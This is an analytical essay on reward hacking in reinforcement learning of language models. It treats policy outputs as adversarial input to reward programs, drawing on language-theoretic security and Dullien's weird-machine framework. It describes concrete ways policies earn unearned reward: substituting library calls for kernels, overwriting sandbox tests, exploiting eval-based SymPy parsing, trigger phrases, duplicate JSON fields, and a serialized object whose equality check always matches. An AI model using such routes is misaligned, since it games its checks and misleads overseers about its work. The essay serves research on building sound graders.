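# Reward evaluators as handlers of adversarial input chosen by an optimizer

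## Reward programs, training by reward, and language-theoretic security

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the policy is a language model, it responds to a prompt with text, and sometimes with a series of actions on a computer. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score, and it is called a reward program if it consists of ordinary executable code.

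A reward program, like a web server or an email client, takes in text from elsewhere and acts on it. Security researchers have spent decades studying how such programs fail. On one view, the policy's output is an attacker's input to the reward program, and a policy that collects reward without doing its task resembles a person writing an exploit. Judging that view takes some knowledge of two fields that rarely overlap, training by reward and language-theoretic security (LangSec). LangSec is a school of security research that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language.

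### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt, such as a competition maths problem, and writes several responses, which differ because the model samples each word from a probability distribution. The evaluator gives each response a score. A training rule then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and the next round starts with the updated model. In *Magistral* (2025), the paper on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, these jobs run on separate pools of machines. Generators write responses, verifiers score them, and trainers update the weights and send them back to the generators in under five seconds. The training rule there compares each response's score with the average for responses to the same prompt. If all the responses to a prompt pass, or all fail, the model has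 nothing to learn from comparing them, so Mistral's engineers discard them.

The designer's intention affects the weights only through the numerical reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, that training on this reward amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

Developers of language models used to get the reward mostly from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human feedback which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for the later stages of training a language model, kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. This function checks whether a response matches the correct answer or obeys a stated constraint, then returns pass or fail. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards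 (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1 made it popular, and by Gupta and Joshi's account it now underpins most open reasoning models. RLVR is cheap and needs no human annotators, and many researchers have assumed that it is hard to game. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey in which RLVR nearly eliminates reward hacking because compilers and proof checkers cannot be fooled. Even if that is true of compilers, a compiler is only one stage of a reward program, and the policy's text goes through all the stages.

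### What a reward program does with its input

*Magistral* uses a reward program to grade maths problems whose answers are numbers or expressions. The program first checks that the response opens with reasoning between one pair of tags and then gives the final answer inside a LaTeX box command. If the layout is wrong, the response gets 0 and grading stops. Otherwise it gets 0.1, and the program extracts the contents of the last box. It normalises this answer and the reference answer so that different ways of writing the same quantity count as equal, then compares them using several parsers and SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A match adds 0.9. Two other pieces of code also process the text. One applies a length penalty of up to 0.1, and the other is a small classifier that predicts the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and adds 0.1 if all three agree.

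A grader's verdict can depend on which packages are installed. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library includes a maths grader that tests for symbolic equality if the math-verify package is installed, and otherwise strips whitespace and compares strings. So "1/2" and "0.5" could earn the same reward on one machine and different rewards on another.

A tool call is a request that a model makes to other software, such as a calendar, usually in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a careful grader for tool calls, which parses the response as a single JSON object, checks the tool's name, compares the argument values with the expected ones, and rejects unrequested or duplicate fields. Each omitted check lets a class of wrong responses earn reward. A grader that only looks for the required fields will reward a call to the wrong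 tool. One that uses pattern matching to extract the object from surrounding prose will reward a response that is mostly extraneous text. If a field occurs twice with different values, a common parser keeps one and drops the other without reporting an error, so the grader can't detect the conflict.

In a coding task, the reward program executes text written by the policy. *Magistral*'s takes the first code block in the answer. If the code is C++, it has ten seconds to compile. The program then picks 20 of the available tests at random (the same 20 for every response in a group) and runs the code on each, with a limit of four seconds and 300 megabytes per test. Only code that passes all of them gets the 0.9 reward.

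*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instructional text, prints a near-minimal program for scoring code with tests, about twenty lines of Python. It writes the candidate code to one file and the tests to another, runs pytest as a separate process, waits three seconds, and returns 1 if the process ends with exit code zero. A comment in the listing warns that a production version needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review. The warning makes sense because a Python test normally loads the code it tests into its own process, so the policy's code runs alongside the tests, and the reward depends on the exit code of that shared process.

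An agent works for many turns inside a sandbox, and everything it leaves there is input to the reward program. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a production coding agent with the tests kept out of its reach. After the agent exits, a checker is placed in the sandbox from outside, runs, and is removed, and the reward is its pass or fail. The paper also reports testing the task environments before training and marking 6.9% of one set invalid, most of them because the environment failed its own check of the starting state. A hidden checker still gives feedback, and Ray points out that a policy needs only repeated feedback from the verifier, not a view of its source. The paper's conclusion that an agent cannot train against a grader it cannot observe therefore does not follow.

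### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing the task that the designer wanted the reward to measure. *TritonRL* (2025) describes an example in which models were asked to write a kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics processor, in the language Triton. Unit tests checked that the code computed the right result, and some models passed them by calling ready-made modules from the PyTorch library instead of writing a kernel.

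No part of that reward program malfunctioned. The tests gave correct results for what they measured, but they did not measure whether a kernel existed. Other hacks depend on bugs, such as the duplicated JSON field. Reward programs also reject some right answers, which can slow training but gives the policy no unearned reward.

### LangSec and what its founders were reacting to

The founding texts of LangSec appeared in late 2011. In November, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) published *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a Dartmouth College technical report. The December issue of ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, carried two shorter articles: *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, and *Exploit Programming*, by Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011).

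Five people wrote the three papers, in slightly different combinations. Len Sassaman was a doctoral student in Leuven who had worked on anonymous email. He died in July 2011, aged 31, before any of the papers appeared. Meredith Patterson was a software engineer who in 2005 had built a language-theoretic defence against attacks on databases. Sergey Bratus, a mathematician by training, worked at Dartmouth with Anna Shubina, and Michael Locasto worked at the University of Calgary.

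Bratus and colleagues complained that computer security kept getting worse despite years of effort. The field had detailed taxonomies of vulnerabilities and many books on secure programming, but certain protocols and file formats kept producing new holes however often people patched them. They also objected that academics in their own profession used "attack paper" as a term of abuse. In their view, a working exploit is a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

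Sassaman and colleagues base their explanation on formal language theory, where a language is a set of strings. All dates of the form 2011-12-01 make up a language, and so do all arithmetic expressions with balanced brackets. A recognizer is a machine that takes a string and accepts it if it belongs to the language. Any program that handles input contains a recognizer, though often nobody designed it as one and its checks are scattered through the rest of the code. Sassaman and colleagues argue that most exploitation happens in the recognizer, and that a system whose valid inputs are hard to parse cannot in practice be secure.

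The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how much computing power is needed to recognize them. A finite state machine, whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states, can check the layout of a date. It cannot check brackets nested to any depth, because the number of open brackets can exceed what its states can track. A machine with a stack can check them, but a stack is not enough when the value of one field determines the structure of another, as a length field does in a network packet. At the top of the hierarchy are languages that only a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can recognize. The technical report's rule is to use a parser only as strong as the input language requires.

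Programmers break this rule by making parsers either too weak or too powerful. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form, the application pastes it into a database query, and the text changes what the query does. Many developers tried to filter such text with regular expressions, but these have only the power of a finite state machine and SQL allows nesting, so some attacks get past the filter. The opposite mistake is to give a simple format a parser with the full power of a programming language, because an attacker who takes control of the parser can use that power. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computing power as a privilege, to be granted as sparingly as access to files. Patterson's 2005 defence applies the idea to SQL. It collects the queries an application needs, reduces the SQL grammar to the rules that produce them, and generates a parser from those rules. The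 article in ;login: claims that this approach gives complete security from SQL injection. For input handling in general, it makes the more modest claim that a provably correct parser reduces the attack surface but does not make the system unexploitable.

### Recognition that no program can do

Some languages cannot have a checker that gives a correct answer for every input. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this for every program and every input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist and the problem is undecidable.

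One can still recognize halting programs in a weaker sense, by running them and accepting those that stop, but this never gives an answer for programs that run forever. The technical report uses the word "decider" only for a machine that always halts with a verdict. Every code-grading reward program needs a timeout, which guarantees a verdict but also rejects programs that are merely slow.

Validity of input becomes undecidable when it depends on what the input does as a program. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that the checks in software that accepts such input will seldom match what its programmers assume about validity, and that no amount of testing closes the gap. They overstate the case when they write that recognizing SQL became undecidable once a recursive clause made the language Turing-complete, or able to express any computation. Their own technical report notes that the major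 open-source databases parse SQL with easily decidable grammars. A parser can therefore decide whether a string is a well-formed query, although predicting what the query will do when it runs is undecidable in general. The same limit applies to grading code. A parser can always tell whether a Python file is well formed, but no program can tell in every case whether the function inside sorts every possible list, and twenty tests check only some of those lists.

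### Input as a program

LangSec's other main claim is that input acts as a program for the machine that reads it. For example, C's printf function prints text according to a format string, in which placeholders beginning with a percent sign stand for values to fill in. Bratus and colleagues describe printf's internals as a parser for the format string joined to a small automaton. For each placeholder, the automaton fetches the next value from the stack, the region of memory where functions keep their working data, and converts it to text. The format string is therefore a list of instructions that printf carries out. This is harmless as long as the programmer writes the string, but some programs passed a user's text to printf as the format string. One seldom-used placeholder makes the automaton store the number of characters printed so far at an address taken from the stack, so a user who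 controlled the string could write chosen numbers to memory locations the programmer didn't intend, using only code already in the program. Informally, a "weird machine" is the unintended computer that an attacker finds inside a program and programs through its input. *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase to a 2009 talk.

The technical report points out that the remedy for printf is simple. Placeholders form a regular language, so a finite state machine can accept exactly the strings that contain none.

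Security is harder when several programs read the same message, because they may interpret it differently. Sassaman, Patterson and the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found this problem between the software that issues web certificates and the browsers that rely on them. An attacker who owned a domain could request a certificate for a name made of a bank's address, a null character and the attacker's own domain. The issuer read the whole name, found that it belonged to the applicant, and signed. Some browsers treated the null character as the end of the name and accepted the certificate as the bank's. LangSec's second principle is therefore that the parts of a system must interpret a message identically, though checking whether two parsers do so is undecidable for all but the simpler classes of language. This put LangSec's founders at odds with Postel's law, the old internet maxim that software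 should be liberal in what it accepts, because liberal parsers tolerate different errors and so come to interpret the same message differently. A repeated JSON field can cause the same problem in tool-call grading if the grader keeps one value and the tool that later receives the call keeps the other.

Maths grading can break the minimal-power rule, even though it looks like the safest of the three tasks. SymPy's parse_expr function turns a string into an algebraic expression using eval, the Python command that executes a string as code. SymPy's *Parsing* documentation therefore warns against using the function on unsanitized input. A grader that passes the policy's answer to parse_expr without filtering it accepts a full programming language when it only needs a number or a formula.

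## Why a policy's outputs count as adversarial input

A grader that executes its input as code causes damage only when it receives damaging input. Web servers often receive such input because people attack them deliberately. A model being trained on maths problems is not obviously attacking its grader, so treating its answers as an attack requires an argument.

1. The policy writes all or most of the evaluator's input.
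2. Training, or a search over many responses, keeps the responses that score well.
3. This selection favours the evaluator's mistakes as readily as it favours correct work.
4. Therefore developers must judge an evaluator by its behaviour on selected inputs. Its average accuracy is not enough.

In this argument, an input is adversarial if some process selected it because of how the evaluator responds to it. A burglar trying keys in a lock selects keys this way, and so does a machine that cuts keys at random and keeps the ones that turn. The argument doesn't require the policy to know that an evaluator exists. Whether some policies deliberately target their evaluators is a separate question.

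The policy writes most of a reward program's input. When the program marks a maths problem, for example, the designer supplies the reference answer and the policy supplies the rest. This input can be selected in two ways. A search draws many responses from a fixed policy and submits one that passed, while training changes the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used rule for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage, (r − m) / sd, where r is the response's reward and m and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

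If one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, and the other seven each get about −0.38. The passing response gets 2.65 whether it solved the problem or got through because of a bug. If one of the other seven was correct but in a format the checker didn't recognise, it still gets −0.38.

### A checker that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a policy gets a hard task right in 0.1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 responses, all 100 right answers pass, and so do 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. The checker's verdict is correct for about 99% of responses, yet 999 of the 1,099 responses that earn reward, or 91%, are wrong. A wrong response that earns reward is an accepted error, and the hacked share is the fraction of rewarded responses that are accepted errors. If the policy were right half the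 time, the hacked share with the same checker would be about 1%.

Even if an evaluator rarely accepts wrong answers, a policy that keeps submitting them will almost certainly get one accepted. If each wrong answer to a task independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 500 passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a search that submits one accepted response at random. Let p be the chance that a response is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Write a = tp for the chance that a response is both right and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. With N tries, the submitted answer is right with probability

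(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches a ceiling of a / s, which is 9.1% in the example. With five tries the search succeeds 0.49% of the time, almost the same as with a perfect checker (0.50%). With 500 tries a search with a perfect checker would succeed 39% of the time, while this one succeeds 9% of the time and gains practically nothing from further tries.

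Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in real code. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of several models, checked them with the original tests of the coding benchmark HumanEval, and treated the results of a much larger test suite as the truth. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When the researchers also penalised each wrong program that passed, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, because tasks that take many tries tend to be hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that in maths the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted as the number of samples grew, and that false passes were more common on harder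 benchmarks.

The 1% in the example also depends on the model whose programs are being checked. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of a model's wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both trends can hold at once. If the weak model's accuracy were 10% and the strong model's 90% (invented figures), Iyengar's rates would mean that about 12% of the weak model's passing programs were wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. Still, a developer who tested this checker on the weak model's programs and then used it on the strong model's would have underestimated its error rate on wrong programs about twentyfold.

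### Why independence is the weak assumption

The 99.3% figure treats 500 wrong answers as 500 independent draws, which they rarely are. A policy tends to repeat the same wrong answer, and most reward programs score the same text the same way every time. Iyengar's data show how much assuming independence can distort such a calculation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

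Evaluators' mistakes also tend to cluster. Of 11,015 wrong answers to problems in the MATH-500 set, a third fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. When judges share mistakes, polling them more times helps little. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so the judges' mistakes were less widely shared there. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses to one prompt, though they add that the prompt's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

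Clustering can make the first accepted error harder to find. Suppose the same 1% average false-accept rate comes from a checker that accepts every wrong answer on one task in a hundred and none on the others. Then 500 wrong tries per task produce an accepted error on 1% of tasks, compared with 99.3% if the errors were independent. But on the affected tasks every answer earns full reward, so the policy can learn nothing about the problem. It is worse if the mistakes cluster around a feature of the response that the policy can reproduce anywhere, such as a phrase or a layout, because a feature that works once then works on every task. The omitted checks that Ray describes in tool-call graders are mistakes of this kind. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

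This difference matters more for training than the hacked share does. One might think that if 91% of rewarded responses are wrong, training must mostly teach errors. If the mistakes are random, it doesn't. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward for a response as

f + (1 − f − m) × r*,

where m is the rate at which the checker rejects right answers and r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Comparison within the group removes the constant f, so the learning signal shrinks only by the factor 1 − f − m, which is 0.99 in the example. The 999 accepted errors have nothing in common. A given kind of wrong answer gets a push up when it is the lucky one in its group and a push down when another response is, and over many groups these cancel. Training would be slow, because right answers turn up so rarely, but it would head the right way.

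Suppose the 999 wrong answers the checker accepted all contain a phrase that it always rewards. The checker's average error rate is still 1%, but a response with the phrase gets the same reward as a right answer, and the policy already produces such responses ten times as often as right answers.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues open their discussion of reward hacking by imagining an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets data written past the end of one area of memory overwrite whatever lies beyond. For the agent, this is how the environment works, and using the bug is as valid as any other way of earning reward. They also say that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", and that the reward function is typically static and cannot respond.

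"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes making the reward function harder to exploit by turning it into an agent too, which would search for cases that the learner rates highly and a human would not. The paper also suggests formal verification, practical testing and a sandbox between the agent and its reward signal, but warns that these won't catch every bug. It says the learner "would like" to find flaws. The argument above doesn't require the learner to want anything, because a rule that keeps whatever scores well is enough to find them.

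Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In the example Amodei and colleagues give, a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more. The designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, and it pours bleach down the drain.

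In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favorable noise. The example with random mistakes is close to this. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a checker validated on ordinary answers then receives kinds of answers that nobody wrote before it was optimized against. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own.

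A policy trained from reward need not have started with a rival goal, so reward hacking does not fit neatly under the last of these, despite the name "adversarial input". The nearest fit is a subcase that Manheim and Garrabrant call the non-causal cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In this subcase, the party in charge gives the agent the metric as its goal, and the agent's own selection pressure then produces extremal failures or worsens regressional ones. A policy that overwrites the tests in its sandbox is closer to the ordinary cobra effect, in which the agent manipulates the metric directly.

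So inputs can be adversarial in the sense used here without adversarial Goodhart in the stricter sense, where the policy actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term in the stricter sense and leaves such cases out, reasoning that the models of the time were too weak for them. It also says that its fitted curves may fail once models are strong enough.

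### How far each premise holds

Some rewards depend on facts that the policy cannot influence. Suppose a policy forecasts tomorrow's temperature and is scored on the gap between its forecast and a thermometer reading. It might exploit the code that parses the forecast, but it cannot change the reading. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar point about agents acting in an environment, which may be unable to give their reward models arbitrary inputs because they have to produce the observations through their actions.

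Physical measurement does not protect a reward evaluator if the policy can influence what the instrument records. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball with a robot claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Amodei and colleagues write that some physical device has to compute every reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle tamper with that device. When a grader evaluates text or code, the policy clearly writes the input.

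A small amount of selection does little harm. Five tries against the imperfect checker were almost as good as five against a perfect one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly explains that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimizing too hard leads away from them. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, uses this idea to define reward hacking as a case where the measure correlates with the true goal over the behaviour of a reference policy, but optimizing the measure yields a policy that does worse on the true goal than the reference did. He presents a theorem that gives a lower bound on the true improvement, based on the gain in measured reward and a term that keeps the policy close to the reference. This is useful only if a decent reference policy exists, because a policy that almost always fails a task will keep failing if it stays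 close to where it started.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, that is, on the size of the rare, large gaps. Over-optimizing may be merely useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the tail is long.

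The premise most open to dispute is that selection favours mistakes as readily as correct work, but there is direct evidence for it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with a known right answer, and corrupted the checker in controlled ways. Flipping verdicts at random delayed learning but left final performance about the same. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% with a clean checker to 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output. Rewarding "Certainly" reduced accuracy less, to 64.3%, since a response can open with that word and still get the sum right.

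Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token trigger phrases and found that a phrase faded out if it was rare at the start and tended to accompany worse answers than average. Gupta and Joshi describe a natural example, in which leaky tests for a set of short Python problems raised training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. The accepted errors did not multiply over 800 training steps because the policy had found no way to produce more of them.

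In these experiments, a checker's average accuracy was a poor predictor of how well training against it would go. In one comparison, the first checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the truth. The second accepted them in only one direction, so it made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses. Training against the second checker still went worse, perhaps because it pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates.

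An evaluator that accepts almost no wrong answers would be a more direct counterexample to the premise. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as such a case because a verified proof is guaranteed correct. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof checker, cannot certify that the statement expresses the problem its author meant to pose. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements.

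A stronger policy can also get more wrong answers past a verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. They call the same decline a hypothesis for verifiers with an answer key, because nobody has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how often a policy produces errors that it can exploit because the verifier accepts them.

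## Weird machines and exploits, defined for a reward program

A wrong answer can earn reward by falling within a loose tolerance or by taking over the grader that reads it. Most security researchers would call the takeover an exploit and would hesitate to say the same of the loose tolerance, but for a long time they had no definition that settled such cases. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, lists informal definitions then in use, which range from "Magic" to overwriting the register that holds the address of the processor's next instruction. He complains that without a definition nobody can reason about a claim such as "a single wrong bit is not exploitable". His *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* supplied a definition a year later.

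### The machine the developer meant to build

A running program's state consists of the contents of its memory and its place in the code. Inputs change that state. Real computers have finite memory, so a finite state machine can model any program, though the machine may need an enormous number of states.

Dullien starts from the machine the developer had in mind, which he calls the intended finite-state machine and which has no bugs by definition. The developer has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes a program that makes it emulate the intended machine. Dullien needs the intended machine to define a bug, because software always does what its code does. A bug can be identified only as a departure from what a bug-free version would have done.

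His example is a machine that stores secrets. It reads a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new and the machine holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair. If it already holds the password, it prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. Otherwise it prints 0.

Some malfunctions do no harm, so the account also needs security properties. These are statements about sequences of states, inputs and outputs that hold for the intended machine, and the attacker tries to make one of them fail in the real program. The secret-keeper's property is that nobody gets a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game. The attacker prepares a machine that will exchange messages with the secret-keeper, an idea inspired by Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, which studies systems that run untrusted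 code after checking a proof about it. The attacker's machine sends some inputs, the defender stores a randomly chosen password and secret, and the attacker's machine sends more inputs. The property holds if the chance that the defender's secret ever appears in the output is at most

n / 2^32,

where n is the number of inputs the attacker sends. That is what plain guessing would achieve.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

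Two mappings connect the intended machine to the computer. The instantiation mapping takes a state of the intended machine to all the computer states that can represent it. There are usually many, since the secret-keeper's pairs could be stored in memory in any order. The abstraction mapping takes a computer state to the intended state it represents. It is partial, because many computer states represent nothing in the intended machine.

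A computer state is sane if the abstraction mapping assigns it an intended state. It is transitory if the computer is partway through an intended step, for instance after writing a password but before writing its secret. A transitory state must lead to the proper next sane state whatever input arrives, and before the program outputs anything. Every other state is weird. A programming mistake, a faulty memory chip or a corrupted disk can put a program into a weird state.

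The program usually can't detect this, so it keeps running code its developer wrote for sane states. Dullien defines the weird machine as the resulting computing device. It starts in a weird state, moves to further states by applying the intended machine's steps to states they weren't written for, and takes further input as its instructions. It stops if the program gets back to a sane or transitory state. Nobody designed its instruction set, so an attacker has to work out what each input does.

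Input helps determine what a program does even when nothing has gone wrong. The developer sees the code as the program and the input as data, while an attacker, who controls only the input, can see the input as the program. Dullien points out that the two views are mathematically equivalent. The attacker's view becomes important once the program enters a weird state, because until then the input can only move the program between states the designer allowed.

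Exploitation has three parts. In setup, the attacker steers the program into a suitable sane state. In instantiation, the program enters a weird state. In programming, the attacker sends inputs that make a security property fail. Those inputs form a program for the weird machine, called an exploit. Dullien argues that showing an attack can perform any computation doesn't demonstrate its power, since a harmless program can also be built to do that.

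### One flipped bit in two programs

Dullien wrote the secret-keeper twice for a simple model computer. One version stores the password-secret pairs in a flat array and searches it from the start. The other uses a linked list, in which each entry holds a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. A second list keeps track of the free entries. The attacker may pause the program once and flip one bit anywhere in memory except the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers.

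The linked list fails. The attacker stores three pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the next entry. The attacker then retrieves two pairs and stores two new ones in the freed entries, so one new entry sits directly in front of the defender's and the other links to it. All of this is ordinary use, and the program is still in a sane state.

Then the attacker flips a bit that raises the link by one. When the program follows the link, it starts reading the entry one cell too late. It treats the stored secret as the password, the entry's own link as the secret, and the next cell, which holds the defender's password, as the link. The attacker sends their own stored secret as a password. The program finds a match, prints what it treats as the secret, and frees the entry by writing the address of a free entry over what it treats as the link. This replaces the defender's password with a number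 the attacker can predict, 12 in Dullien's diagram. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

The flat array remains secure against the same attacker. Dullien lists five things a flip can do to stored pairs and shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same output with ordinary inputs. For example, if a flip changes a secret whose password the attacker knows, the attacker could instead have retrieved the pair and stored the altered version. If the attacker doesn't know the password, the flip doesn't reveal it. Two of the five lead to weird states, where either two pairs share a password or a stored secret has become 0. From there the program can only stay in the same kind of state or return to a sane one. The slides also cover flips in an empty slot, where the program either prints 0 or overwrites the slot.

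To reach the right place in the array, imitating a flip may require filling as many as 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and then emptying them. That takes 9,998 extra inputs, which Dullien rounds to 10,000. The flip therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which is a chance of about 1 in 430,000. The proof assumes that the program is secure when nobody flips a bit, and it relies on two lemmas that Dullien leaves readers to check against the code.

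Both programs ran their instructions in the intended order, so neither attack hijacked control flow. The two programs also show that provable correctness differs from non-exploitability. Dullien calls a program provably correct if software alone cannot put it into a weird state. A program is non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads harmlessly back to a sane one. A linked-list program could therefore be provably correct and still leak its secrets after a single bit flip.

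### The same terms for a reward program

Dullien did not write about machine learning, but his terms carry over to reward programs.

| Dullien's term | In a reward program |
|---|---|
| Intended machine | A grader that rewards exactly the correct responses |
| Emulator | The real grading code, with its parsers, libraries and test runner |
| Input | The response, plus any files or processes an agent leaves in its sandbox |
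| Security property | No reward without a correct response |
| Sane state | Memory that represents a stage of proper grading, such as "the answer is 52" |
| Transitory state | A half-read answer |
| Weird state | Memory that represents no stage of grading any response |
| Setup | Getting the grader or the sandbox into a suitable sane state |
| Instantiation | The part of the response that puts the grader into a weird state |
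| Programming | The part of the response that then steers the grader to a reward |
| Exploit | A response that gains unearned reward by programming the weird machine |

A reward program that scores an agent can receive a large input. The agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, work in a sandbox with a shell and Python, and write files that a test harness parses and scores.

A grader that rejects right answers departs from its intended machine but does not violate the security property, which only rules out rewarding wrong answers. The property also allows for luck, since a policy that guesses the right number has given a correct response. Guaranteeing "no reward without solving the problem" would require a bound like the one in Dullien's game, which does not penalize guesses but limits how much they can win.

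A policy that can only submit responses is weaker than Dullien's attacker in one respect, because it isn't given a bit flip and has to reach a weird state through input alone. Hardware faults aside, a provably correct grader would be enough against such a policy. The bit-flip model becomes relevant if a bug lets a response corrupt the grader's memory.

Once a grader has entered a weird state, its score is no longer evidence about the response. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for tools that search for bugs by feeding programs many generated inputs, records data only up to a program's first bug, because the program is then in a weird state and any later data is unreliable. A reward program can't do the same unless it detects the problem, because it produces its score at the end of the run. If the same grading process handles many responses without restarting, one response could also corrupt its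 state and set up an exploit for a later response, as the attacker's early inputs did in the secret-keeper.

A weird machine can arise even when no single component is at fault. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), a paper on software that chains AI services together, describes two evaluation stages that are each correct but form a weird machine when one feeds the other. The machine's instructions are the inputs that pass the first stage and that the second recognises as executable. A maths grader that extracts an answer and passes it to SymPy's `parse_expr` can have this structure.

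### A toy grader in two variants

Suppose the question is 17 × 3, so the reference answer is 51. The intended machine waits for a response, holds one number, compares it with 51 and outputs 1 or 0.

The first variant accepts an optional minus sign followed by one to nine digits, converts them to an integer and compares it with 51. Any other text scores 0. If the response is "51", the grader holds the number 51 and outputs 1. If it is "52", the grader holds 52 and outputs 0. If it is a page of Python, the grader rejects it at the first character that isn't allowed. All these states are sane or transitory. The response still chooses the grader's path, so it is a program in Dullien's sense, but one written in a language that can only supply an integer or be rejected.

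The second variant is a grader designed to be reused for fractions and matrices, so it requires the answer as a saved object, in a format that stores the object's type along with its contents. It rebuilds the object in memory and checks whether the object equals 51. Python and several other languages let a type define what "equals" means, so the check runs the comparison code that came with the object.

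If the response contains a plain 51 or 52, this grader passes through the same states as the first one. But a response can also contain an object whose comparison code reports a match with anything. Once the grader has rebuilt this object, its memory holds something that isn't a number. The intended machine has no such state, so the grader is now in a weird state. It then runs the comparison, which its author wrote for numbers. The comparison calls code from the response, which reports a match. The grader outputs 1 and returns to a sane state, ready for the next response.

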